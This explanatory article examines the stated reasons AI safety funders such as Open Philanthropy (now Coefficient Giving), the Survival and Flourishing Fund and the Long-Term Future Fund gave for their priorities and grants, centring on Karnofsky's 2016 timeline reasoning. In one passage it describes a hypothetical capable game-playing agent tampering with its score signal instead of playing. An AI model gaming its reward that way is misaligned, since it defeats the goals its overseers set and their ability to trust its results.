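# Stated reasons in AI safety grant writeups and funder strategy documents

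## What do AI safety funders publish, and what counts as a stated reason?

AI safety is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of them. Much of the money for it has come from philanthropists, and a few of these funders have been unusually willing to explain their decisions publicly, in strategy posts, yearly letters, pages on single grants and, in one case, long signed assessments of individual PhD students. A stated reason is any consideration that a funder gives in such a text for a priority, a grant, its size or its timing. Whether that consideration influenced the decision is a separate question that is harder to answer.

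### Four funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its older documents carry that name. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple still provide most of the money, which totalled over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Staff investigate and approve the grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its AI safety work to 2015. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (drawing people into the field and training them), and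 according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It relies on changing panels of evaluators, called Recommenders, who assign a numerical value to each additional dollar an applicant could receive. Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each Recommender, and a procedure called the S-process computes the grants, which he can then adjust. The fund has run rounds since at least 2021. It expected to distribute $19.86 million from its 2024 round (SFF, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024), and its announced total for 2025 was $34.33 million (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) put the AI share of the 2025 round at 86%,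 or about $29 million. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The Long-Term Future Fund works on a much smaller scale. It pools donations, and its fund managers score and vote on applications. It was making grants by 2019, spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 and expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. Judging by their one-line descriptions, about fifteen, worth roughly $1 million, funded work on AI, and others funded work on subjects such as pandemics and forecasting.

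The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of these funders. Its money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In a September 2022 post, its team wrote that it had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, later updated the post to note that the team had resigned and FTX had filed for bankruptcy that November.

These four funders are not independent sources. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million, and the two had an arrangement to share the cost of one grant. Beckstead relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports when explaining his forecast of AI progress. So when two of these funders cite similar dates for advanced AI, they may be relying on the same analysis.

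### Kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Before or after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy post | Head of a programme or other senior staff | Applicants, recruits, other donors | Both: defends past choices, announces new ones |
| Annual review | Chief executive or senior staff | Donors, recruits, the public | Mostly after |
| Grant page | The funder's staff | The public | After |
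| Payout report | The individual fund manager | Donors and applicants | After |
| Table of recommendations | The fund's administrators | Applicants, the public | After |
| Donor's statement of priorities | The donor | Evaluators and applicants | Before |

The last column probably matters most. A text written before the decision can show what a funder was weighing at the time, whereas a later one may contain reasons that someone thought of while writing it. Tallinn's priorities come before the decision, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund attaches them to its call for applications, but they aren't binding. According to a copy of the fund's FAQ on the listings site Granted AI, evaluators are free to support work outside the priorities and sometimes do. A few of Open Philanthropy's investigations also predate the 2016 strategy posts that made AI a priority. One is *Potential Risks from Advanced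 Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey of the area from around 2015.

Grantees see some of these texts before the public does. The Long-Term Future Fund shows its payout reports to the people they cover, and can refer applicants to private donors if a public report would be difficult for them. Longterm Wiki's *Altruistic Technology Labs — Work on Biological Risk Prevention* reproduces a grant page for a biosecurity group, which includes a note that the group's staff reviewed it before publication. Such review probably removes some unflattering reasons, though Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, still published his worry that one grantee's earlier research had attracted only six citations.

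Readers can also easily mistake the author of a text for the people who made the decision. Four of the fund's six managers gave the top score to a grant for the independent researcher John Wentworth, a fifth scored it lower and the sixth did not score it. Yet a payout report groups its rationales under individual managers' names. Beckstead warned in a footnote that the probabilities in his post were his own, and not necessarily those of the Future Fund's team or its funders.

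The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes almost no reasons for its grants. Its tables have a purpose column, but nearly every entry is some variant of "General support". Further explanation is available only if a Recommender publishes separately. Zvi Mowshowitz did so in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), where he gave his views on the organisations he had examined and acknowledged that lack of time had forced him to rely heavily on heuristics.

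### Forecasts, results and general claims of progress

A timeline estimate is a claim, in numbers or in words, about when advanced AI will arrive or how likely it is by a given date. In 2022, for example, Beckstead gave a 20% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 1 January 2043. That estimate depends on his definition, which counts as AGI any AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as having, for every job a human can do, a program that does it for $25 an hour or less. Open Philanthropy has preferred the term transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and a date for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives an estimate in words in the 2026 strategy post, reporting that many experts now think transformative AI could come within the next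 few years.

A capability result is a named AI system, a benchmark score or a demonstration. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger named two models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. He also cited the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a software task can be before AI models fail at it half the time.

A general claim that AI is advancing is vaguer because it gives no date and names no result. In its early investigation, Open Philanthropy wrote that, according to machine learning researchers, there had been "substantial progress in machine learning in recent years".

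Searching for system names is a poor way to find capability results that served as reasons. Coefficient Giving mentions ChatGPT only to date the start of its AI work, "seven years before ChatGPT". Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* reproduces the text of a $37,000 grant for measuring how a group of experts performs on a virology benchmark, so the benchmark is part of the funded work rather than a reason for it. Other phrases are harder to classify. The 2026 strategy post lists the "rise of agentic coding", meaning AI systems that write software with little supervision, among the grounds for urgency, but this is a general progress claim because it names no system. Revenue growth at AI companies, from the same list, is neither a timeline estimate nor a capability result.

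### Why this field, why this grant, why now

Cause-level reasons are reasons for funding AI safety at all, or for funding it more. Coefficient Giving compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much difference additional money could make). In its case for AI safety, it also cites companies' incentives: they collect the rewards of more capable systems quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall largely on other people.

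The reasons given for a grant explain why the funder favoured one recipient over another. When Gleave explained a grant of up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge, he wrote that only one academic laboratory, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. He added that the best academic AI research happens in the top twenty or so universities, and that he had found several strong candidates in a list of the laboratory's prospective students. None of these reasons requires a view on when AGI will arrive. A funder who settled that question when choosing the field has little reason to revisit it for each laboratory. The SecureBio text ends by placing the grant within Open Philanthropy's "focus area" of risks from advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy had chosen earlier, in a separate decision. If a grant page doesn't mention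 timelines, that is therefore weak evidence that they played no part.

Reasons for giving now rather than later can apply to either level. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave two such reasons for its whole AI programme. The first was that transformative AI might arrive soon. The second was that a wave of new philanthropic money might follow, which organisations could use well only if they had already started growing. The head of the programme also thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, so timelines seem to affect that person's view of how quickly to fund the field more than whether to fund it.

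Some of the reasons funders give for acting quickly are unrelated to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD partly because waiting for other funders' deadlines would have delayed his start by a year.

### Acting on forecasts and reacting to results

Historians of the field need to know which kind of evidence persuaded funders. Funders who trust forecasts can make grants while AI systems are still unimpressive, whereas others wait until the systems produce results. If early funders relied on forecasts, the field grew because of arguments and surveys, but if they waited for results, it grew in good part because of the AI laboratories' own successes.

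In its remark about ChatGPT, Coefficient Giving claims to have acted early, and its early investigation partly fits that claim. The investigation cites surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines doing most human professions within 10 to 40 years, but it also calls confident forecasts "difficult or impossible". Berger, by contrast, says he was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed, and each year he partly expected progress to slow. By March 2026, after several years in which it had not slowed, he saw continued fast progress as the default.

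Forecasts and results are hard to separate as reasons, because results change forecasts. The 2026 strategy post reports shorter timelines, "largely in response to" progress in capabilities, agentic coding, company revenues and daily use of AI. These results changed the forecast, which then moved the funder, so an account that credits only the forecast leaves out where it came from. How much forecasts depend on results varies from person to person. Beckstead based his 20% mainly on general priors about how long technologies take and on expected progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning had impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but not enough to move him far from those models.

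Forecasts also affect how much people can learn from a result. Berger stressed that new models had reached benchmarks much faster than most forecasters and domain experts predicted, and he would have learned much less from the same scores without those predictions.

AI progress can also affect grantmaking without changing a funder's timelines. According to Berger, Coefficient Giving saw in early 2025 that better AI systems were making experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful research approaches. Its technical team responded with a detailed call for proposals. These changes or shorter timelines could equally explain a rise in grants after rapid AI progress, so the timing alone can't show which was the reason. A funder's advance commitment about what would change its mind is more useful. Beckstead comes close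 to one in a post, writing that the Future Fund's thinking about AI would change significantly if its probability of AGI by 2043 went below 10% or above 45%.

### Reasons, motives and causes

A motive is what actually moved the decision-makers, whether or not they published it. A cause is anything that affected the outcome, including factors nobody considered.

In an invented example, a foundation gives a university laboratory $2 million to study deception in language models, and the grant page cites the laboratory director's publications. The programme officer had hesitated over the application for months, then approved it the week after a coding agent did several days of her work in an afternoon. The foundation could afford the grant only because its donor's shares in a chip company had tripled in value. The publications are the stated reason, her experience with the coding agent is a motive,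 and the rise in the share price is a cause. Nobody has lied, and the publications may well have been a motive too, since without them she might have picked another laboratory.

As in this example, some real funders have wealth tied to the value of AI companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which they moved into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, was worth an estimated $500 million. That is small beside Moskovitz's personal fortune of $11 billion and the roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures, so the stake alone can't account for much of their giving. Their total exposure to AI may be larger. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI, but gives no figures. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026),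 in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

If that is right, AI progress can increase safety funding without changing any funder's mind. Better systems raise company valuations, which makes donors richer, and the donors give more. Funders don't always leave this wealth unmentioned, and Coefficient Giving cited the expected money as a reason to build organisations early.

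## Why did Open Philanthropy say it made AI a priority in 2016?

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that it planned to make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led the organisation, gave the reasons in two blog posts, one about when transformative AI might arrive and one about whether a philanthropist could do anything useful beforehand. Open Philanthropy mainly committed its senior staff's time, which was scarcer than its money. Karnofsky wasn't sure he would find large grants to make in 2016 and wanted to prepare for later years.

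His staff had published an investigation of the same cause in 2015, and in September 2016 he described how he had changed his mind about it. Readers can compare the reasons given at the time with these earlier and later accounts.

### At least 10% within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the probability of transformative AI arriving within 20 years at no less than 10% with "moderate robustness", and no less than 1% with "high robustness". Robustness is his term for how well an estimate would hold up under further investigation. He was fairly (but not highly) confident that the most thorough investigation possible would still arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

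The event is broader than the arrival of AGI. By his detailed definition, any of three developments would probably count:

- AI systems able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
- AI systems able to do, at roughly the cost of employing people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages.
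- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives a change of that size itself.

A system could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, so a 10% chance is a weaker claim here than it would be for AGI. Karnofsky wrote that the many possible routes to meeting it were important to his view.

He also compared the figure with his estimates for other technologies, as part of his case that 10% was a considered judgement and not just a number he would give to anything he couldn't rule out. He gave a probability of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to an extremely effective broad-spectrum cancer drug reaching the market (excluding AI-driven breakthroughs in both cases). He had previously argued against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that enormous stakes justify a donation however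 small the chance of success.

### From image recognition to a funding priority

Across the two posts, the results achieved by AI systems support the decision indirectly, by way of the timeline estimate:

1. Deep learning, a general method of fitting complex models to data, had quickly improved performance on several different tasks.
2. A few broadly applicable methods might therefore be enough for AI to match people across a wide range of intellectual work.
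3. If so, transformative AI might need only a small number of further breakthroughs, and the chance of it within 20 years was at least 10%.
4. A 10% chance of such a large change made the cause unusually important, and 20 years was soon enough to make it urgent for a philanthropist.
5. Few funders were working on the problem and useful work seemed possible, so AI should get more senior staff time than any other focus area.

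The evidence for the first step came from a list compiled by Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy had hired Dewey, who had worked at two institutes concerned with AI risk, to survey the field. The list was based on what Karnofsky's technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. It therefore left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which might have seemed more significant to outsiders. Open Philanthropy qualified several of the results in the post or its footnotes. The ImageNet error rate in the table is the share of pictures for which a system's five best guesses did not include the correct label.

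| Task | Results cited | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | Error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, against 5.1% for a trained human | Such systems generally did badly on images very unlike ImageNet's photographs |
| Speech recognition | Error on one data set fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015; a system called Deep Speech 2 beat trained humans on three of four other tasks | Researchers used more varied benchmarks than in vision |
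| Go | AlphaGo beat a professional in 8 of 10 games in October 2015, and the top player Lee Sedol in 4 of 5 in March 2016 | It was debatable whether this was surprising, given the investment and hardware |
| Atari video games | A DeepMind system reached human-like performance on many games without specialised tuning for each | A separate copy of the system learned each game |

The second step depends more on the range of tasks than on any single score. Karnofsky contrasted two views of AI research. The first is that progress needs a very large number of specialised insights, because tasks such as reading a scientific paper and designing an experiment require fundamentally different algorithms. The second is that a few general methods will work almost everywhere. AlphaGo's victory fits either view. Less impressive work was better evidence for the second view: researchers had applied deep learning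 to describing images, translating phrases and answering questions, though often without reaching human performance. Karnofsky still considered the recent results only "suggestive evidence". He thought that much of the field's history looked more like the first view, and that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both.

### Three advisers and a survey

The 10% figure came mostly from discussions with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford, rather than from a calculation based on the ImageNet scores. Karnofsky described the three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do as much good as possible. They were relatively junior, and he warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

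For several months they had been writing a document on "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but AI researchers had not yet reproduced. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky reported that none of the problems clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or further study of the human brain, and that many might have overlapping solutions. Some, such as unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled), could be hard enough to slow the field dramatically. Taken together, the group's subjective views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

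The best available survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, gave similar results. Its respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20 years, even though he considered the survey's standard mostly stricter than his own. He gave the survey less weight than his advisers' analysis because he believed the respondents had answered more or less off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also suspected that their dates could be too early, because people who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast the field was growing. (His evidence of that growth included a list of well-funded laboratories. One was Vicarious, and he disclosed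 in a footnote that Good Ventures was an investor in it.) Finally, he objected that an average counts researchers who work on a very general method the same as everyone else, so it would miss the possibility that one such method is nearly sufficient.

Extrapolating trends helped even less. The most relevant extrapolations were estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. That might already have happened, and had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years, but it would indicate very little about what AI systems could do with the power.

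Karnofsky chose a few people's long discussions over many people's quick answers. That is defensible if discussion makes forecasts more accurate, but discussion can also just make them more alike, and he had no test to tell which had happened. The advisers' judgement was also not independent of the published results, because they had influenced which results Dewey listed, and Amodei is the first author of the paper Open Philanthropy cites for Deep Speech 2.

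### What would have lowered the estimate, and what stayed private

Karnofsky named several findings that could have led him to a probability below 10%. The advisers might have identified a larger and more diverse set of open problems, or given different odds at the end of the exercise. He would also have thought quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been several decades short of the brain's estimated processing power. He doesn't mention slower progress on ImageNet or a defeat for AlphaGo. Worse results would presumably have made the advisers more pessimistic, but the omission suggests that the results affected him largely through other people's interpretation of them.

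He acknowledged that outsiders could check little of this. His view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and he didn't expect the post to be very convincing. Readers could repeat his search for surveys and trends and, with technical help, confirm that deep learning had advanced. But he had not published the list of core open problems, and even with the list, readers would have needed to share his trust in the people who wrote it, which came from a great deal of personal contact. His only suggestions for sceptical readers were to form close relationships with their own technical advisers or become experts themselves.

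He gave the most weight to discussions that the post only summarizes. The post also devotes a good deal of space to ImageNet and AlphaGo, which anyone could look up, so counting how often he mentions each kind of evidence would overstate how much those results influenced his estimate.

In the second post, Karnofsky worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his view of the cause too strongly. Open Philanthropy had tried to correct for this by approaching researchers it had no strong relationship with, especially sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and had 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and came away slightly more positive about the cause. But a few high-profile researchers they suspected were highly sceptical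 declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the subject. The conversations could have exposed an obvious mistake, but they were a weak test of whether 10% was better supported than 2%.

Staff also described the series of posts as part of a communications strategy. Karnofsky feared that exaggerated media coverage could provoke premature regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. He therefore had reason to sound measured and to stress, as he did, that he expected AI's effects to be good on balance. This doesn't make the reasons insincere, but it could have affected which ones he emphasised.

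### How the forecast entered the case for the cause

In the second post, Karnofsky assessed AI by Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Under importance, he considered two main dangers. People might misuse technologies made possible by advanced AI, or highly capable systems might pursue badly specified goals in ways nobody could stop. He thought a catastrophic accident of the second kind was fairly unlikely overall, but possibly likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He judged the stakes to be so much larger than in any US policy cause he had examined that they more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years".

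That reasoning follows from a general policy. A month earlier, Karnofsky (2016) had explained in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy would accept a high risk of failure in pursuit of very large successes. It was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. A 10% chance is enough for a funder with that policy to act on, but many other foundations could have accepted the same forecast without changing their plans.

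He chose a 20-year period because he thought philanthropy often contributes most by supporting people and institutions for decades while a field grows. On that view, something that might happen within 20 years is already urgent. He said that if he had thought the probability of transformative AI within 20 years negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it as highly that year. In the posts, he did not specify how highly he would have ranked it at a probability between negligible and 10%, such as 3%.

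Open Philanthropy also considered the risks neglected, for reasons that had little to do with when advanced AI might arrive. Only a few organisations worked on these risks, and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk had been the main funder of a research programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, but was now concentrating on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

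Tractability had been his biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical work done now would be irrelevant. The forecast that transformative AI might be only 20 years away weakened that argument. He also changed his mind because conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was plenty worth doing however long transformative AI took, and he still thought it was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

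The only AI system he named in this second post was DeepMind's Atari player, which the first post had cited as evidence of progress. Here he used it to explain a risk. If a system that learns to maximise its game score were far more capable and had access to the outside world, it could tamper with the signal that reports the score instead of playing the game.

### The 2015 investigation

By May 2016, AI had been one of Open Philanthropy's priorities for over a year. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that an update in March 2015 named it a priority within the programme on global catastrophic risks. The grant, of $1,186,000, followed that August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. The next month, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that staff had raised the cause's priority since making the grant. All of this happened before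 AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player, in October 2015, so AlphaGo can't be why Open Philanthropy entered the field, though it might have contributed to the larger commitment of 2016.

The investigation also came out in August 2015. Open Philanthropy described it as a shallow overview, produced with a fixed amount of work to help decide what to research next. It argued that the risks were plausible, the potential stakes extremely large and the uncertainty extreme, and that this combination favoured preparing. It had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing and found most of them unconvincing. It also gave weight to an open letter in which prominent researchers had called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. Where signatories had not thought about losing control of AI, Open Philanthropy saw a further reason for concern, because people well placed to examine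 the problem were not doing so.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy took its AI timeline from Müller and Bostrom's survey, and staff said they had not vetted the respondents' judgements. Their own guess was that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. They counted this against acting early, because others might later do the important work better. Their first question for further research was whether anyone could get a better sense of how close advanced AI was.

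Open Philanthropy's stated reasons hardly relied on capability results. The only performance record in the main text is from chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Staff cited it to show how uncertain the speed of future progress was. Amodei and Steinhardt were already advising Open Philanthropy, and according to footnotes, they had reviewed and approved particular passages.

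Nine months later, Open Philanthropy treated the survey as secondary evidence, relied mainly on its advisers' analysis and the deep learning results, and saw a period of 20 years as a reason to hurry. The order of events allows for the suspicion that it chose the cause first and found the forecast afterwards. It is also the order one would expect if Karnofsky's statement about a negligible probability was accurate, because AI would then have qualified as a focus area without the forecast and moved up the list once he had it.

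### The account of September 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting this work, and that the change was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's taking it on. Because the organisation had deliberately given individual leaders' judgement a large role in such decisions, his change of mind is better evidence of its motives than it would be at a foundation run by committee.

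The full version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, is mostly about experts. Karnofsky had known since 2007 about the arguments of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that had long warned about AI with goals unlike people's. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in machine learning and began to suspect that most had never engaged with the question. He then expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made a similar case to MIRI's. Instead it received a lot of positive attention, a leading AI researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. He called this the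 most dramatic change. Reports from a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico confirmed it, and he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

Older documents support this part of the account. In June 2014, before the conference, Karnofsky wrote that he was trying to learn whether the lack of activity reflected justified confidence or mere inaction, and that he hoped to make AI a priority if it was inaction. The September account quotes this passage. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update", after pausing its own investigation to wait for it.

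Timelines get much less space. The full version says that during 2015 Karnofsky "significantly changed" his mind about how soon to expect transformative AI, and that this and other developments made the cause more appealing. The published summary leaves timelines out. Neither version names AlphaGo, ImageNet or any other capability result, though the full version does mention the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does). Karnofsky had once thought that advanced AI would probably work like a tool, offering answers for people to act on, and that people could inspect its reasoning. The new methods made agents that pursue goals look easier to build than tools, and made their workings look very hard to inspect. He therefore treated progress in September as evidence of how dangerous transformative AI might be, whereas in May he had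 treated it as evidence of how soon it might come.

The two accounts give different reasons, mostly because they answer different questions. The May posts present the case for the cause as it stood then, and Karnofsky promised to explain separately how his views had changed. The experts' silence had kept him from taking the risk seriously, and once he reinterpreted that silence, the timing estimate could affect how highly he ranked the cause. In both accounts, he gives his growing confidence in long-range prediction as a reason and attributes it partly to reading he had done in his own time.

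The May and September accounts agree less on what had held him back. In May he wrote that he had long seen the cause as important and neglected, and had mainly doubted its tractability. According to the September account, in 2012 he still considered the lack of expert support a strong sign against MIRI's work, and in early 2015 he wondered whether *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift had brought in so much attention that the cause was no longer neglected. He may have held all these doubts at different times, but the May posts don't say that the lack of expert support had ever been the main obstacle.

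*Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a guide Open Philanthropy compiled much later, says the organisation began funding this work partly because it thought AI could be transformative, and directs readers to the first May post for the probability. Its explanation omits experts' silence and the Puerto Rico conference.

Karnofsky also considered less flattering explanations. He judged that his changing social circle had played a "relatively minor" role in his warmer view of effective altruism. At the time he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy and later at the FTX Future Fund, and heard more of the community's views through him. He also credits conversations with friends in machine learning, but doesn't name Amodei, Olah or Steinhardt, on whom the 10% timeline estimate had depended so heavily. Friendship may have mattered more to that estimate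 than to anything he was discussing in the passage, since it gave him access to the advisers and much of his reason to trust them. He also considered whether he had resisted the case for so long out of stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status company. He wrote that it didn't feel that way to him, and that he knew of no good way to find out.

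## How have Open Philanthropy's strategy documents justified its AI spending since 2017?

Open Philanthropy's staff have explained each sharp rise in its AI safety giving differently. Giving more than tripled between 2016 and 2017, which staff attributed almost entirely to a single grant. Spending on technical research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and staff said AI progress had made safety research more productive. The organisation, now Coefficient Giving, expects its AI commitments for 2026 to be nearly three times those of 2025. This is the only one of the three increases for which staff listed shorter timelines first among their reasons.

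### One large grant and an unchanged forecast

In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky put the 2016 AI grants at about $11 million, roughly half of which went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Staff had concentrated on creating places for technical safety research in universities and on supporting existing organisations that could use money straight away. He expected to give a broadly similar amount in 2017. He called AI a "very long-time-horizon cause" and added that he couldn't yet point to any tangible impact, so he apparently meant that results would be slow to appear.

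Later that year, Daniel Dewey, by then the programme officer in charge of AI, explained the work to an effective altruism audience in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017). He repeated Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Open Philanthropy had said "20 years" in 2016, and he named the year instead so that he wouldn't keep saying "20 years" as time passed.

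Staff had kept the same estimate but found another use for it. In 2016 Karnofsky had used it to help rank AI against other causes. Dewey described using it to choose work within the cause, and said that "a major criterion" was whether a project would be useful if AGI came within about 20 years. Staff increasingly thought that Open Philanthropy could make the biggest difference if timelines turned out to be short. A funder can reason this way even if it thinks short timelines are unlikely, as long as its money would matter much more if AGI did come soon.

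It is less clear how much the criterion ruled out. Dewey's main strategy was to build research fields, so that transformative AI wouldn't take the world by surprise before many people had spent their careers thinking about it. He thought this would obviously be valuable over several decades. He also argued that it was among the best ways to prepare for short timelines, because machine learning PhD students already had many of the necessary skills and could start on safety problems soon. If the plan looks good under both long and short timelines, the forecast probably had little effect on the decision to choose it.

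His other reasons concerned funding and tractability. He had thought that growing attention to AGI might bring in other funders, but few had appeared. AI researchers had also been easier to talk to than staff expected, so he now put the cause's tractability towards the high end of staff's earlier range. To illustrate the risks, he showed a picture of a panda altered to make an image classifier misidentify it. He used it to show how fragile AI systems were, whereas Karnofsky had cited ImageNet scores as evidence of how fast they were improving.

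Open Philanthropy gave far more for AI in 2017 than Karnofsky had expected. His *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported about $40 million, of which $30 million was one grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, the total would have been about $10 million, slightly less than the year before. Dewey described the grant as an unusually active partnership, meant to pool the two organisations' talent and resources. Karnofsky's review does not attribute the increase to a changed timeline or a capability result, and nothing in the organisation's published forecasts accounts for it.

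Karnofsky didn't plan to keep growing at that rate, and thought it could be several years or more before Open Philanthropy tried to raise its total giving much further. He tentatively expected to recommend large sums for work aimed at the long-term future, but considered it "generally less shovel-ready" than work with nearer benefits and was thinking about holding money in reserve for it. His reasons were a shortage of ready projects and unfinished work on how to divide money between causes, though long timelines could also lead a funder to save. Hiring was a major priority for 2018. AI was still among the major focus areas in Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, and total giving again came to well over $100 million.

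### Forecasts in staff members' own names

Between 2020 and 2023, members of Open Philanthropy's staff published several long reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly it might change the world. The one that most resembles a planning tool is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020). In outline, as Open Philanthropy describes it in a guide published in October 2024, Cotra asked when AI could take over the hardest and most impactful tasks that people do, and treated this largely as a question of cost:

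1. How much computing power might it take to train a model that could do those tasks?
2. How will better algorithms, cheaper computing and the money available for training affect who can afford it?
3. When, given those trends, could leading AI companies or governments pay for the training?

A funder could use the resulting dates to apply a test like Dewey's or to decide how fast to spend. A capability result affects the dates only indirectly, for example by persuading the forecaster that an AI model will need less computing power than she had assumed. Cotra revisited the report in 2022 and described how some of her predictions had changed. Such forecasts can change because AI systems did something surprising or because the forecaster rebuilt part of the forecasting model, so an earlier date doesn't by itself show that new results caused the change.

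Her approach differed from Karnofsky's in 2016, when he relied on his advisers' judgement. In 2020, her colleague Joe Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. In one report, Tom Davidson set aside the technical questions and looked at how long other technologies had taken to develop. These reports rely mostly on trends, costs and historical comparisons.

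Open Philanthropy also wrote in the guide that these writings were not its "institutional view" on AI, because "No such view exists", and that programme staff often disagreed. The AI programme's own web page was much vaguer than the reports, stating only that substantial progress appeared possible in "the coming decades", perhaps to the point where machines outperform people in nearly all intellectual fields. A date from Cotra's report is therefore evidence of one well-informed employee's view rather than the organisation's. It may have influenced her colleagues a good deal, but nobody had publicly tied a budget to it.

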